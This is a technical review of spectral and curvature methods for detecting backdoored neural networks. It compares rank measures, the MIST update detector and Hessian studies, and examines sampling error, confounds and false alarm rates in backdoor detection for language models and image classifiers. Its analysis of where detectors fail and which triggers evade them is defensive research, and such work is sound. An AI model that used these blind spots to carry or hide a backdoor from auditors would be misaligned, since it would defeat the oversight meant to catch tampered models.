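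Before using a decoy's activations as a baseline, researchers need to check that the backdoored model answers the decoy normally. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports experiments in which backdoored models also misbehaved in response to trigger words other than the ones in their training data. If a decoy sets off the backdoor, subtracting its effect removes part of the signal researchers want to measure.

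## Rank measures in training without a backdoor

Well-chosen prompts remove only some of the reasons a backdoored and a clean model might differ in rank. Two clean models also differ in rank because of their training settings, random seeds and the inputs sampled for the measurement. A gap between backdoored and clean models is informative only if it is larger than these gaps between clean models.

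### Training settings

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small language models and measured the effective rank of each one's unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The models are modelled on OLMo, an open language model, and have between 4 and 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings. At each of six sizes, they varied the batch size (the number of text sequences per training step), the weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights towards zero), the learning rate and the amount of text. They used Roy and Vetterli's formula with unsquared singular values and divided the result by the largest possible rank, so 100% means all the singular values are equal.

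| Change in training | Effective rank | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Higher, especially in small models | Better up to a point, then worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Higher | Worse in the smallest models, better in larger ones if moderate |
| Higher learning rate | Almost unchanged | Better in small models, worse in larger ones |
| Learning rate falls to 10% of its peak instead of 0–1% | Higher | Worse |
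| More text | Higher | Better |

Batch size and weight decay had the clearest effects. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a few very common tokens dominate the updates in small batches and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions. They also suggest that weight decay keeps any one direction from growing too large. The effect of more text is harder to interpret because the runs with more text also used larger batches.

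Effective rank varied widely even among models that predicted text about equally well. Among the smallest models, those with a loss of about 6.5 had effective ranks from 10% to 80%. At 28 million parameters, models with a loss near 5 ranged from 40% to 80%. Replacing the Pile, a mixed text collection, with the web corpus C4 raised the effective rank of a 28-million-parameter model only from 74.4% to 75.0%. Using one shared matrix for input and output tokens raised it to 81.0%.

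Earlier work had linked a low effective rank in this matrix to poor performance. Across the 108 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70, so models with a higher effective rank tended to do better. When Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for the training settings, the correlation shrank to −0.13, which is not statistically significant. (Another table in the paper gives −0.26.) Within single model sizes, a significant correlation remained only among the 18 models of the largest size, at −0.48. In *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, Shehper and Vaswani (2026) likewise found that effective rank only weakly distinguished overfitting from generalisation in 3-billion-parameter models trained with the Adam optimiser.

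The same confusion could easily arise in a study of backdoors. If the backdoored models were trained with small batches and the clean ones with large batches, effective rank might separate the two groups very well even if the backdoor had no effect on it.

These results describe whole weight matrices after pretraining, so they don't apply directly to weight differences after fine-tuning. For example, the learning rate hardly affected effective rank in these results, but changing it can cause false alarms in detectors that examine weight differences.

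### Damage that raises rank

Fine-tuning also changes the rank of activations, and not always in the expected direction. Researchers who monitor training often take a falling rank as a sign of damage, an assumption inherited from work on image models. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) tested this assumption on Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters. Wang fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, using four recipes with three seeds each. The first recipe was ordinary, the second restricted the data to one type of question, the third multiplied the learning rate by 15, and the fourth cycled through the same eight examples.

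The measurements used 256 held-out texts totalling about 31,000 tokens. Each token contributed one row of 1,024 values from the last layer, and Wang rescaled every row to the same length. The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds, after centring.

| Recipe | Loss on held-out text | Effective rank, squared values |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.53 ± 0.01 | 174.8 ± 1.6 |
| One type of question | 2.59 ± 0.01 | 179.4 ± 1.1 |
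| 15 times the learning rate | 3.15 ± 0.16 | 183.2 ± 4.2 |
| Eight repeated examples | 4.43 ± 0.31 | 329.2 ± 14.4 |

The eight repeated examples did the most damage and nearly doubled the effective rank, so a monitor that checks only for falling rank would score these models as the healthiest. Stable rank also rose, from 7.7 to 11.0. Wang doesn't report it, but it can be calculated by dividing the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, which rose from 650 to 820, by the top eigenvalue, which fell from 84.8 to 74.5. The high learning rate lowered the effective rank computed from unsquared values and slightly raised the version computed from squared values, though that rise was within the noise between seeds.

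Rank rose after damage in all three seeds. This is strong evidence that damage can raise rank, but it comes from one small model and one type of damage.

Ordinary fine-tuning also affected the effective rank, which fell from 192 to about 175 on the same measurement, a drop of roughly eleven times the standard deviation between seeds. For this reason, the detector MIST includes a model of such benign change.

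### Centring can reverse the result

In a second set of runs, Wang trained each seed for 300 ordinary steps and then continued for another 600 steps under different recipes. One recipe switched to grade-school maths problems at eight times the learning rate. These models got better at maths but worse at the original task, so the change was partly successful learning. The table shows how much the effective rank from unsquared values changed in each of the three seeds. The changes for ordinary training are calculated from the start and end values that Wang gives.

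| Recipe after step 300 | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.0, +2.9, +1.2 | −0.9, −0.2, −0.7 |
| Eight repeated examples | +99.6, +109.4, +95.8 | +66.0, +74.0, +64.6 |
| 15 times the learning rate | +14.4, +10.5, −1.5 | −4.7, −6.7, −16.4 |
| Maths problems | +13.7, +18.0, +15.9 | +3.3, +3.8, +3.7 |

With the high learning rate, the centred measure fell in every seed, but the uncentred measure rose in two of the three. Two researchers with the same activations could therefore report opposite effects if one subtracted the mean and the other didn't. The uncentred measure also rose by similar amounts with a badly chosen learning rate and with useful training on maths.

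The likely reason is a change in the mean activation. Every row has the same length, so the squared length of the mean and the variation around it add up to a constant, and the variation grows when the mean shrinks. In the 1,000-step runs, Wang found that token vectors were less similar to each other under the high learning rate than under the ordinary recipe, which implies a shorter mean. The mean contributes one very large singular value to the uncentred matrix, so when the mean shrinks, the uncentred effective rank can rise even if the remaining variation becomes more concentrated.

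Centring doesn't always remove the effect of a dominant direction. In the raw activations of a middle layer, in the model as its developers released it, one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance around the mean, which gives a stable rank of 1/0.995, or 1.005. Wang attributes this low value to massive activations, a few extremely large values that are common in language models, rather than to complete collapse. After Wang rescaled each token's row to the same length, the top direction's share fell to 5.8%, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 17. The stable rank of the raw activations is already close to its minimum of 1, so a backdoor that added another dominant direction could leave it nearly unchanged.

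### When stable rank rises and effective rank falls

Even with the same inputs and centring, stable rank and effective rank can indicate opposite trends in whether a network is becoming more or less concentrated. Gowda and Mittal give an example from a convolutional network trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, where they recorded both measures in every layer over 300 passes through the training data.

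| | After 1 pass | After 50 passes | After 300 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 9.9% | 83.5% | 90.4% |
| Stable rank, average over layers | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Effective rank, average over layers | 166 | 53 | 33 |
| Stable rank, lowest layer value | 1.19 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

The average stable rank rose by about a third while the average effective rank fell by four fifths. This can happen when a few singular values just below the largest grow and many small ones nearly vanish. Suppose a matrix has singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, plus a hundred of 0.1, and training changes them to 3, 2 and 1, with the rest zero. The stable rank rises from 1.44 to 1.56, while the effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, falls from 55 to 2.7.

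The last row of the table also shows that a network can work well even when a layer has a low stable rank. One layer had a stable rank of 1.05, yet the network classified nine pictures in ten correctly. Its effective rank never fell below 10 in any layer, so the weaker directions still carried information. A high stable rank doesn't guarantee that a network works, either. In the same study, 18 of 192 plain convolutional networks kept a stable rank above 1.5 throughout training, and all 18 failed to learn because their gradients had vanished.

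### Sampling error

All these measurements come from a finite number of inputs, which alone can change the measured rank considerably. In the earlier example without a trigger, the activations are pure noise in $d = 100$ dimensions, so the true top eigenvalue is 1 and the true stable rank is 100.

With $n$ samples, some directions will show a variance slightly above 1 by chance and others slightly below. The top eigenvalue is the variance along whichever direction happens to vary most, so it tends to come out too high. A standard result of random matrix theory gives its approximate size:

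$$\hat\lambda_1 \approx \left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2.$$

Chance deviations in different directions mostly cancel, so the sum of the eigenvalues stays close to 100 and the measured stable rank is too low. The participation ratio is less biased because it averages over all the eigenvalues. Its measured value is about $d/(1 + d/n)$.

| Samples | Top eigenvalue | Stable rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
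| 200 | 2.91 | 34 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 58 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1.21 | 83 | 99 |
| 100,000 | 1.06 | 94 | 100 |
| True value | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Measuring the stable rank of two identical models, one on 200 inputs and the other on 10,000, would give 34 and 83. Even with 10,000 inputs, or a hundred per dimension, the estimate is off by 17%.

Stable rank is hard to estimate for pure noise because no direction stands out. The error is small in the earlier example of a backdoored model with a top eigenvalue of 10 and a stable rank of 10.9. With 200 samples, the corresponding formula for one strong direction gives a top eigenvalue of about 10.6 and a stable rank of about 10.3. But a trigger that lowers the true stable rank ninefold, from 100 to 10.9, would appear to lower it only a little more than threefold, from 34 to 10.3. Using the same number of samples for both measurements makes them comparable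 but doesn't remove the error.

When there are fewer samples than dimensions, the number of samples also limits the rank measures. A matrix with 200 rows has at most 200 nonzero singular values, so none of the measures can exceed 200, even in a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

### Unstable leading directions

The directions can be even less reliable than the rank. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, asks whether adding noise to stored activations can hide the prompt that produced them. Bell relies on the directions in which a small change to an activation most affects the loss, and estimates them from the covariance of loss gradients, using one gradient per prefix (a short opening stretch of text).

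To test these estimates, Bell split 400 prefixes into two halves and computed the 128 leading directions from the first half. The table shows the share of the gradients' total squared length that lay within those directions in each half. The last column gives the average share for 128 random directions, which is 128 divided by the width of the layer.

| Model | First half | Second half | Random directions |
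|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.7% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.5% | 6.2% | 2.5% |

The leading directions from the first half captured nearly everything in that half, but in the other half they captured only about twice as much as random directions. The first figure is high partly because 200 gradients give at most 200 nonzero eigenvalues, so the top 128 would hold 64% of the total even if all 200 were equal.

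The second half's own 128 leading directions captured about 99% of that half, but they had little in common with those from the first half. Comparing only the percentages would make the result look almost perfectly replicated. A stable summary of the spectrum is no evidence that the directions are stable, which has to be checked by testing the directions from one sample on another.

Bell's finding applies to gradients and to 128 directions taken together. A single strong direction in the activations, such as the one that separated triggered from ordinary prompts in the sleeper agents, could be much more stable. An auditor who wants to interpret that direction can easily check its stability with the same split-half test.

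### Models as the unit of replication

Comparing two models on the same inputs can remove some of this noise, because an unusual text affects both measurements. Models with similar spectra also have similar sampling errors when the number of inputs is the same. Both measurements have to use the same layer, rescaling and centring.

Treating tokens as independent samples overstates the precision of such a measurement. Wang's 31,000 tokens come from only 256 texts, and tokens in the same text have related activations, so they carry less information than 31,000 independent ones would. Resampling whole texts gives a more realistic estimate of the error than resampling tokens.

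But measuring on more text doesn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the model again, so Wang counts each training run as one observation, however many tokens or checkpoints it supplies. Among the ordinary runs, one seed had a centred effective rank of 814.2 and the other two had 812.9 and 813.1, while the noise within a seed was about 0.5. Treating repeated measurements of each run as independent could easily produce a "significant" difference between models with the same recipe and no backdoor.

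Differences between seeds can be much larger. Bell trained a small transformer from scratch with three seeds and computed a ratio from the spectra of two covariance matrices. The ratios were 9.9, 16.5 and 32.4.

Wang also tested a monitor calibrated on too few clean runs. The monitor combined five spectral measures and flagged changes in either direction. Wang set its thresholds on two of the three ordinary runs, tested it on the third, and repeated this until each run had served as the test. The monitor raised a false alarm every time, even with thresholds 12 to 20 standard deviations from the average. Combining measures makes the problem worse. In a simulation with twelve independent measures, Wang chose thresholds that gave no false alarms on two clean series. On new clean series, at least one measure raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

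The number of models also limits how convincing a perfect result can be. Suppose a study has three backdoored and three clean models, and the backdoor has no effect on stable rank. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six models, so one time in 20 the backdoored ones will have the three highest values by luck, giving an AUC of 1. If the researcher would also have accepted the three lowest values, the chance is one in ten. With five models of each kind, it falls to one in 126, but trying the measure on dozens of layers raises it again.

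Additional seeds help only if the recipes match, because more runs can't remove a difference in batch size between the two groups.

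## Activation spectra across model updates: the MIST detector

A detector can allow for the differences between clean models by measuring them first. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026) do this in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* with a detector called MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking). They consider a company that has trained an image classifier on trusted data and later fine-tunes it on new data that nobody has fully inspected. The company still has the old version, the original training data and a clean test set. MIST uses these to judge whether the update changed the model's activations in a way that clean data would not.

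In MIST, a "spectrum" is a histogram of activation values, not a set of singular values, and "regression" refers to regression testing, the software practice of checking that a new version of a program hasn't broken anything. MIST compares one update with a set of clean updates, and this comparison would work the same way with stable rank in place of the histogram.

### Computing the distance between two versions

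MIST reads the pre-activations of the network's last convolutional layer, the values its neurons compute before the nonlinear step. It uses only clean test images, so the defender needs no triggered inputs. MIST processes one version of the model as follows.

1. Run the test images through the model and group them by the class that the model predicts.
2. Rescale each image's vector of pre-activations so that all its values lie between −1 and 1.
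3. Divide this range into bins and count how many values fall into each, pooling all the neurons and all the images in the group.
4. Divide the counts by their total, so that they form a probability distribution.

This gives one histogram $S_c$ for each class $c$. The distance between the old and new versions is then

$$d_c = \sqrt{\sum_b \big(S_c^{\text{new}}(b) - S_c^{\text{old}}(b)\big)^2},$$

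where $b$ runs over the bins. Suppose there are four bins and the old model's values are spread over them as 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. If an update changes this to 10%, 42%, 38% and 10%, the distance is 0.028. If it moves values outwards, to 15%, 35%, 35% and 15%, the distance is 0.1.

Pasini and colleagues write that they normalise the vector "by its absolute value", which is unclear. Dividing each number by its own absolute value would leave only −1 and 1, so they presumably divide by the vector's length or by its largest absolute value. The choice matters because dividing by the largest absolute value would let a single neuron change the whole histogram. If the neuron with that value doubled its activation, all the other values would be halved after rescaling.

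The histogram also discards the arrangement of the values, which determines the singular values. Take two images and two neurons. In one model, each image activates a different neuron, and in the other, both images activate the same one:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices consist of two ones and two zeros, so their histograms are identical, but the first has a stable rank of 2 and the second a stable rank of 1. A backdoor could therefore change the stable rank without changing the histogram, or the reverse, so MIST's results are not direct evidence about stable rank.

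Pasini and colleagues chose histograms because the activations of individual neurons vary greatly between training runs, even with the same architecture and data. That reason is weaker for a model and its fine-tuned successor, because their neurons largely correspond. Pooling the activations into a histogram also loses information about which neurons changed.

### Setting the expected change

MIST simulates clean updates to model what they look like. It splits the original training data into two equal halves, trains a network from scratch on the first half, fine-tunes it on the second, and records the distance $d_c$ for every class. Pasini and colleagues repeated this with 15 different splits. This gives a table with 15 rows and one column per class, from which MIST computes the average distances $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.

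It then measures the distances $x$ for the update under test and combines them into a squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$D^2 = (x - \mu)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu).$$

Its square root, $D$, measures how far the update lies from the average in standard deviations, accounting for how the distances for different classes tend to rise and fall together. $\hat{\Sigma}$ is an adjusted estimate of the covariance.

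Suppose there are two classes, and across clean updates the distance for each has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, with a correlation of 0.8 between the two distances. An update with distances of 0.05 and 0.05 has a $D^2$ of 4.4. An update with distances of 0.05 and 0.01 changes the model less overall but has a $D^2$ of 40, because clean updates rarely affect one class without the other. MIST can therefore flag an update for an unusual pattern of change as well as for a large change.

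The threshold comes from the chi-squared distribution, which $D^2$ would follow if the distances were Gaussian and the defender knew $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ exactly. Pasini and colleagues set it at the 99.9% level, which is 29.6 for ten classes, so in theory only one clean update in a thousand exceeds it. But 15 updates are very few for estimating $\Sigma$. The ordinary estimate would put more than half of all clean updates above 29.6 with ten classes, and it has no inverse with 43.

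MIST reduces this problem with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard adjustment that pulls the estimated covariance towards that of uncorrelated variables with equal variance. This makes the calculation stable, but it doesn't restore the stated false alarm rate of one in a thousand. Measuring the actual rate requires tests on more clean models.

### Detection after one update and after two

Pasini and colleagues used ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, and four image datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CelebA (faces). They made CelebA an eight-class task by combining three yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person is smiling. For each dataset, they inserted backdoors with eight attacks and repeated every experiment ten times with new random splits of the data. Each detector's false alarm count is the same for all eight attacks on a dataset, so they evidently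 used the same ten clean models for every attack. That makes 320 backdoored models but only 40 clean ones.

The raw distance from the old checkpoint, without the covariance or the threshold, had an average AUC of 0.95. The full detector was then tested on models that had received a single update and on models that had received an extra clean update beforehand. The counts below are totals over the eight attacks.

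| Collection | Classes | Average AUC of raw distance | Caught after one update | False alarms | Caught after an extra clean update | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.99 | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| SVHN | 10 | 0.96 | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 1.00 | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA | 8 | 0.85 | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |

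(In the paper's table for the second experiment, the column headings are in the wrong order, but the accuracies beside the counts show which is which.)

After one update, MIST caught 286 of the 320 backdoored models (89%) and raised no false alarms on the 40 clean ones. Its average accuracy, which gives clean and backdoored models equal weight, was 95%. Forty clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a detector with a 7% false alarm rate would still raise none about one time in twenty.

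The extra clean update reduced the accuracy to 89%, which Pasini and colleagues describe as graceful degradation. But the whole drop came from false alarms on clean models, which rose from none to 6 of 40, while the number of backdoored models caught rose from 286 to 297. One more round of clean fine-tuning therefore pushed 15% of the clean models over a threshold meant to flag one in a thousand. If one update in a hundred were poisoned, only about one alarm in 17 would be real at these rates.

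Both changes would follow if the extra update increased the measured distances of all the models, whether backdoored or not. The cause is hard to identify because it isn't clear what the reference was. The algorithm compares each version with the previous one, whereas the discussion of the results describes drift from the original checkpoint. If the reference was the original checkpoint, the remedy is simply to simulate clean updates of the same total length. Pasini and colleagues themselves suggest recomputing the baseline when new clean data becomes available.

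### Comparison with other detectors

MIST did much better than three existing detectors on the same models. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the model predict a given class, ABS stimulates individual neurons and measures how the output changes, and FeatuRE tries to reconstruct the trigger from its effect on the internal features.

| Detector | Average accuracy | Backdoored models caught | False alarms |
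|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | 95% | 286 of 320 | 0 of 40 |
| FeatuRE | 75% | 202 of 315 | 6 of 40 |
| ABS | 73% | 170 of 320 | 3 of 40 |
| Neural Cleanse | 64% | 185 of 319 | 12 of 40 |

MIST had the highest accuracy in 24 of the 32 combinations of attack and collection, tied in seven and lost to FeatuRE in one. The other detectors failed mostly on triggers that are spread over the picture or vary from one picture to the next. For example, FeatuRE missed all ten CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a faint wave pattern, while MIST caught seven of them.

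However, MIST has more information than the other three methods, as Pasini and colleagues acknowledge. It has a clean earlier version of the same model and the data to simulate clean updates, while the others examine only the finished model. The results show how useful a trusted earlier version can be, but not that histograms are the best way to use one. A simpler baseline with the same information, such as the size of the weight difference between the two versions, would have helped to test that.

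### Whether the backdoor caused the distance

The results depend on how the clean and poisoned updates differed. Pasini and colleagues created the backdoors with the default settings of a public toolkit described in *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), but they report no learning rate, number of steps or amount of data for the clean updates. If they ran the clean updates with a separate script and gentler settings, the backdoored models would have moved further from the checkpoint even without triggers. One would expect near-perfect separation for eight very different attacks if MIST detects backdoors in general, but also if all the backdoored models came from one training script and all the clean ones from another.

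The amount of data is slightly less of a concern. The paper formally describes poisoning as adding poisoned images to the clean ones, which would make a poisoned update larger. But the toolkit's data-poisoning attacks alter a chosen share of the existing images, so the total doesn't change. *SoK* (2023), a study of trigger characteristics in image classifiers, also replaced clean images with poisoned ones to keep the total constant. Even then, the poisoned update contains fewer clean images than the clean one.

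The training procedure may differ for three of the attacks. Wu and colleagues classify Input-Aware, TrojanNN and WaNet as attacks that require control of the training as well as the data. The table shows their classification and the AUC of the raw distance, averaged over the four collections.

| Attack | Trigger | Attacker controls training | Poisoned images keep correct labels | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
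| Blended | Faint overlaid pattern | No | No | 0.99 |
| BadNet | Fixed visible patch | No | No | 0.98 |
| TrojanNN | Synthetic pattern | Yes | No | 0.98 |
| SSBA | Invisible, different for each image | No | No | 0.96 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Yes | No | 0.96 |
| Input-Aware | Visible, different for each image | Yes | No | 0.94 |
| Refool | Reflection, as if in glass | No | Yes | 0.92 |
| SIG | Faint wave pattern | No | Yes | 0.90 |

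Control over training can't be the main explanation, since Blended and BadNet don't require it and have the highest AUCs. The difference may instead come from the labels. Refool and SIG have the lowest AUCs, and they are the only attacks here that put the trigger on images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. The other six train the network on wrong labels, and learning these may disturb the activations on clean images. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gap between Refool and Input-Aware is small. Pasini and colleagues also don't report how often each backdoor worked, so the models MIST missed may have had weak backdoors.

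Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that poisoning affects performance on clean images. In one of their attacks, the backdoored model correctly classified 99% of a sample of clean training images when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but only 92% when 10% was. MIST measures activations on clean images, so it could be detecting this poorer fit. Detecting poorer fit would still help a company decide whether to reject an update, but ordinary labelling mistakes could also trigger the detector.

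It is also unclear why a dormant backdoor would change activations on clean images. *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* found that certain neurons have clearly different pre-activation distributions on clean and poisoned data. That finding applies when the trigger is present, but MIST never shows the model a trigger.

The evaluation had no matched control, because no clean update contained the trigger with correct labels. Such a control would be easy to make for the six attacks that change labels. Two further sets of models would help to separate the other explanations: updates run through the toolkit with no poisoned images, and updates with the same share of random wrong labels but no trigger. If MIST still distinguished the backdoored models from all of these, the evidence that it detects backdoors would be much stronger.

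The results also don't show where in the network the change occurs, because Pasini and colleagues give figures only for the last convolutional layer. In preliminary experiments, they found that detection was consistently worse when they added other layers.

### Obstacles in language models

The evaluation covers small image classifiers, and several parts of the method would need changes to work on language models. MIST groups inputs by predicted class, and the evaluation had at most 43 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and fifteen clean updates are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of that size. If the rescaling uses the largest value, the massive activations that Wang observed in a language model would also push nearly all the other values into the bins around zero.

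Training fifteen large language models from scratch is also infeasible, but a defender could instead fine-tune one base model several times, as Khilar did for weight differences. A harder problem is that the method assumes new data follows the same distribution as the old. This is reasonable for a classifier that receives more pictures of the same traffic signs, but people often fine-tune language models to change their behavior. A clean update that teaches a model a new language or output format could look as anomalous as a poisoned one, unless the defender's reference updates include similar changes.

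## Hessian curvature in backdoored and clean classifiers

MIST measures what an update did to a model's activations. Other studies use the Hessian to examine the loss around the finished weights. An auditor can do this with a single model and some labelled data, but the published results conflict. Two papers find that backdoored image classifiers are sharper than clean ones, meaning their loss rises more steeply when the weights change. A large benchmark finds that most backdoored classifiers are relatively flat on clean images. A study of text classifiers finds that backdoored models are flatter than clean ones, but only after a deliberate perturbation of the weights.

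### Top eigenvalue, trace and Frobenius norm

Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. In the worst case, a step of length $s$ in the sharpest direction raises the loss by $\tfrac12 s^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the top eigenvalue. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12 s^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ on average, where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. The same noise also changes the gradient, and the mean squared length of that change is $s^2\|H\|_F^2$, where the squared Frobenius norm $\|H\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

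For the Hessian, stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. The trace can't replace the Frobenius norm because negative eigenvalues cancel positive ones in the trace. A Hessian with eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and −4 has the same trace as one with eigenvalues 3, 0, 0 and 0, but their stable ranks are 1.72 and 1. If no eigenvalue is negative, the trace divided by the top eigenvalue is an upper bound on the stable rank.

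### Estimation without the full matrix

All the standard estimates use products of the Hessian with a vector $z$, which require only gradients:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla L(w + hz) - \nabla L(w)}{h} \quad\text{for small } h.$$

Power iteration finds the top eigenvalue. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by $H$, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along the $i$-th eigenvector by $\lambda_i$, so the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue comes to dominate. Convergence is slow if the second eigenvalue is close to the first. At a ratio of 0.9, the second component's size relative to the first is still 12% of its starting value after 20 rounds. Stopping early underestimates the top eigenvalue and therefore overestimates the stable rank, by 11% if the eigenvalue is 5% too low.

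Random vectors give the two sums. Let the entries of $z$ be independent standard normal numbers. Its components $z_i$ along the eigenvectors are then standard normal too, and their squares average 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[z^\top Hz\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i z_i^2\Big] = \mathrm{Tr}(H), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\|Hz\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \lambda_i^2 z_i^2\Big] = \|H\|_F^2.$$

The same Hessian-vector product gives both estimates, and averaging over $k$ random vectors reduces the error. For the squared Frobenius norm, the relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/(k\cdot\mathrm{PR})}$, where PR is the Hessian's participation ratio. With 100 vectors, this error is 2% if the participation ratio is 50 and 14% if one eigenvalue dominates, so the estimate is noisiest for Hessians of low stable rank.

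The Lanczos method uses the same Hessian-vector products as power iteration but keeps all the intermediate vectors. After $m$ products, it yields an $m \times m$ matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues closely match those of the Hessian. The matrix also shows roughly how the Hessian's other eigenvalues are distributed. According to Granziol and Flynn (2025) in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, this takes about as much computation as $2m$ gradients.

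### Sharper or flatter

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning*, trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the loss on the clean training images. They report that the Hessian's top eigenvalue and trace were larger for a backdoored model than for a benign one. They attribute this to the backdoored model having to fit two distributions, clean and poisoned, which leads training to a sharper minimum.

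They then removed the backdoors by fine-tuning on a clean set about 1% the size of the training set. The table shows the curvature before and after fine-tuning the whole network. The ratios are calculated from the published values.

| Attack | Top eigenvalue, before → after | Trace, before → after | Trace divided by top eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 573.8 → 4.42 | 6,626 → 25.4 | 11.5 → 5.7 |
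| Blend | 715.5 → 4.65 | 7,598 → 27.8 | 10.6 → 6.0 |
| Trojan | 616.3 → 3.41 | 8,046 → 26.2 | 13.1 → 7.7 |
| Dynamic | 564.2 → 2.34 | 7,109 → 15.8 | 12.6 → 6.8 |

The attacks' success rates fell from 100% to below 5%, and accuracy on clean images fell by four to seven percentage points. The top eigenvalue shrank by a factor of 130 to 240, while the ratio in the last column only about halved. If negative eigenvalues are negligible, the stable rank was at most 13 before and at most 8 afterwards. Most of the change was therefore in the scale of the curvature, which stable rank does not measure.

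In *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks*, the same group (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) tracked the top eigenvalue through training for four attacks. The backdoored and benign models differed little at first. The gap became clear after about 100 passes through the data, when clean accuracy and attack success had nearly levelled off.

The 2024 paper also includes a theorem, which is weaker support than it seems. It gives an upper bound, over all possible weights, on how fast the gradient can change, and the bound is larger for a loss that includes poisoned samples. But this bound doesn't determine the curvature at the weights where training stops, so a model with the larger bound could still end up at a flatter point.

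Wu and colleagues measured the same two quantities on the same architecture and dataset in their benchmark, also with 10% of the data poisoned. They computed the Hessian separately on clean and poisoned versions of 1,024 randomly chosen images. On clean data, most of the backdoored models were at relatively flat points. They single out WaNet, an attack that warps the image slightly, as the exception, because its model had a top eigenvalue of 176.2.

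Three attacks that use one trigger for all images were even flatter on poisoned data than on clean images. Attacks whose trigger varies with the image, including WaNet, could be very sharp on poisoned data. BadNets was also very sharp, although its trigger is a fixed patch.

*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied text classifiers with triggers such as a style or a sentence structure, which have no fixed words to search for. Its detector slightly changes the weights of one attention layer until the model assigns a chosen label to a few trigger-free texts. It then checks whether other texts also receive that label with similar confidence. This happens more readily in a backdoored model, because the weight change can activate the backdoor without the trigger.

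The full paper, *CLIBE* (2024), compares the Hessians of ten benign and ten backdoored models after this change. It uses random vectors to estimate the sum of each Hessian's squared eigenvalues, where the Hessian covers the 1,771,776 weights and biases of one layer's query, key and value matrices. The sums were much smaller for the backdoored models. The comparison doesn't include the top eigenvalue, so the stable rank is unknown.

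| Study | Data for the loss | Result | Clean model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues, 2023 | Clean training images | Backdoored model sharper | Yes |
| Karim and colleagues, 2024 | "Training samples"; the introduction refers to the clean distribution | Backdoored models sharper | Yes |
| Wu and colleagues | 1,024 images, clean and poisoned separately | Mostly flat on clean data, mixed on poisoned data | No |
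| Zeng and colleagues | Evidently trigger-free texts with the attacker's label | Backdoored models flatter after a weight change | Yes |

### Data, attack or training recipe

Some of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Wu and colleagues call their backdoored models flat without measuring a clean one, so those models could still be sharper than clean models. For the text classifiers, the Hessian describes altered weights and a task of giving wrong labels. A backdoored model has already learned a way to produce the attacker's label, so it is unsurprising that the loss for that label is flatter.

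Zeng and colleagues also found that the deliberate weight change was essential to their detector. On one set of BERT models, the detector caught 97.5% of those with one type of backdoor and falsely flagged 7.5% of benign models. Without the weight change, it caught only 7.5%, the same as its false alarm rate. That test used the models' outputs rather than the Hessian, but it shows that a dormant backdoor may have little effect on behaviour on ordinary inputs.

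The choice of data matters whenever poisoned images enter the loss. The Hessian is then a weighted average,

$$H_{\text{train}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,H_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,H_{\text{poisoned}},$$

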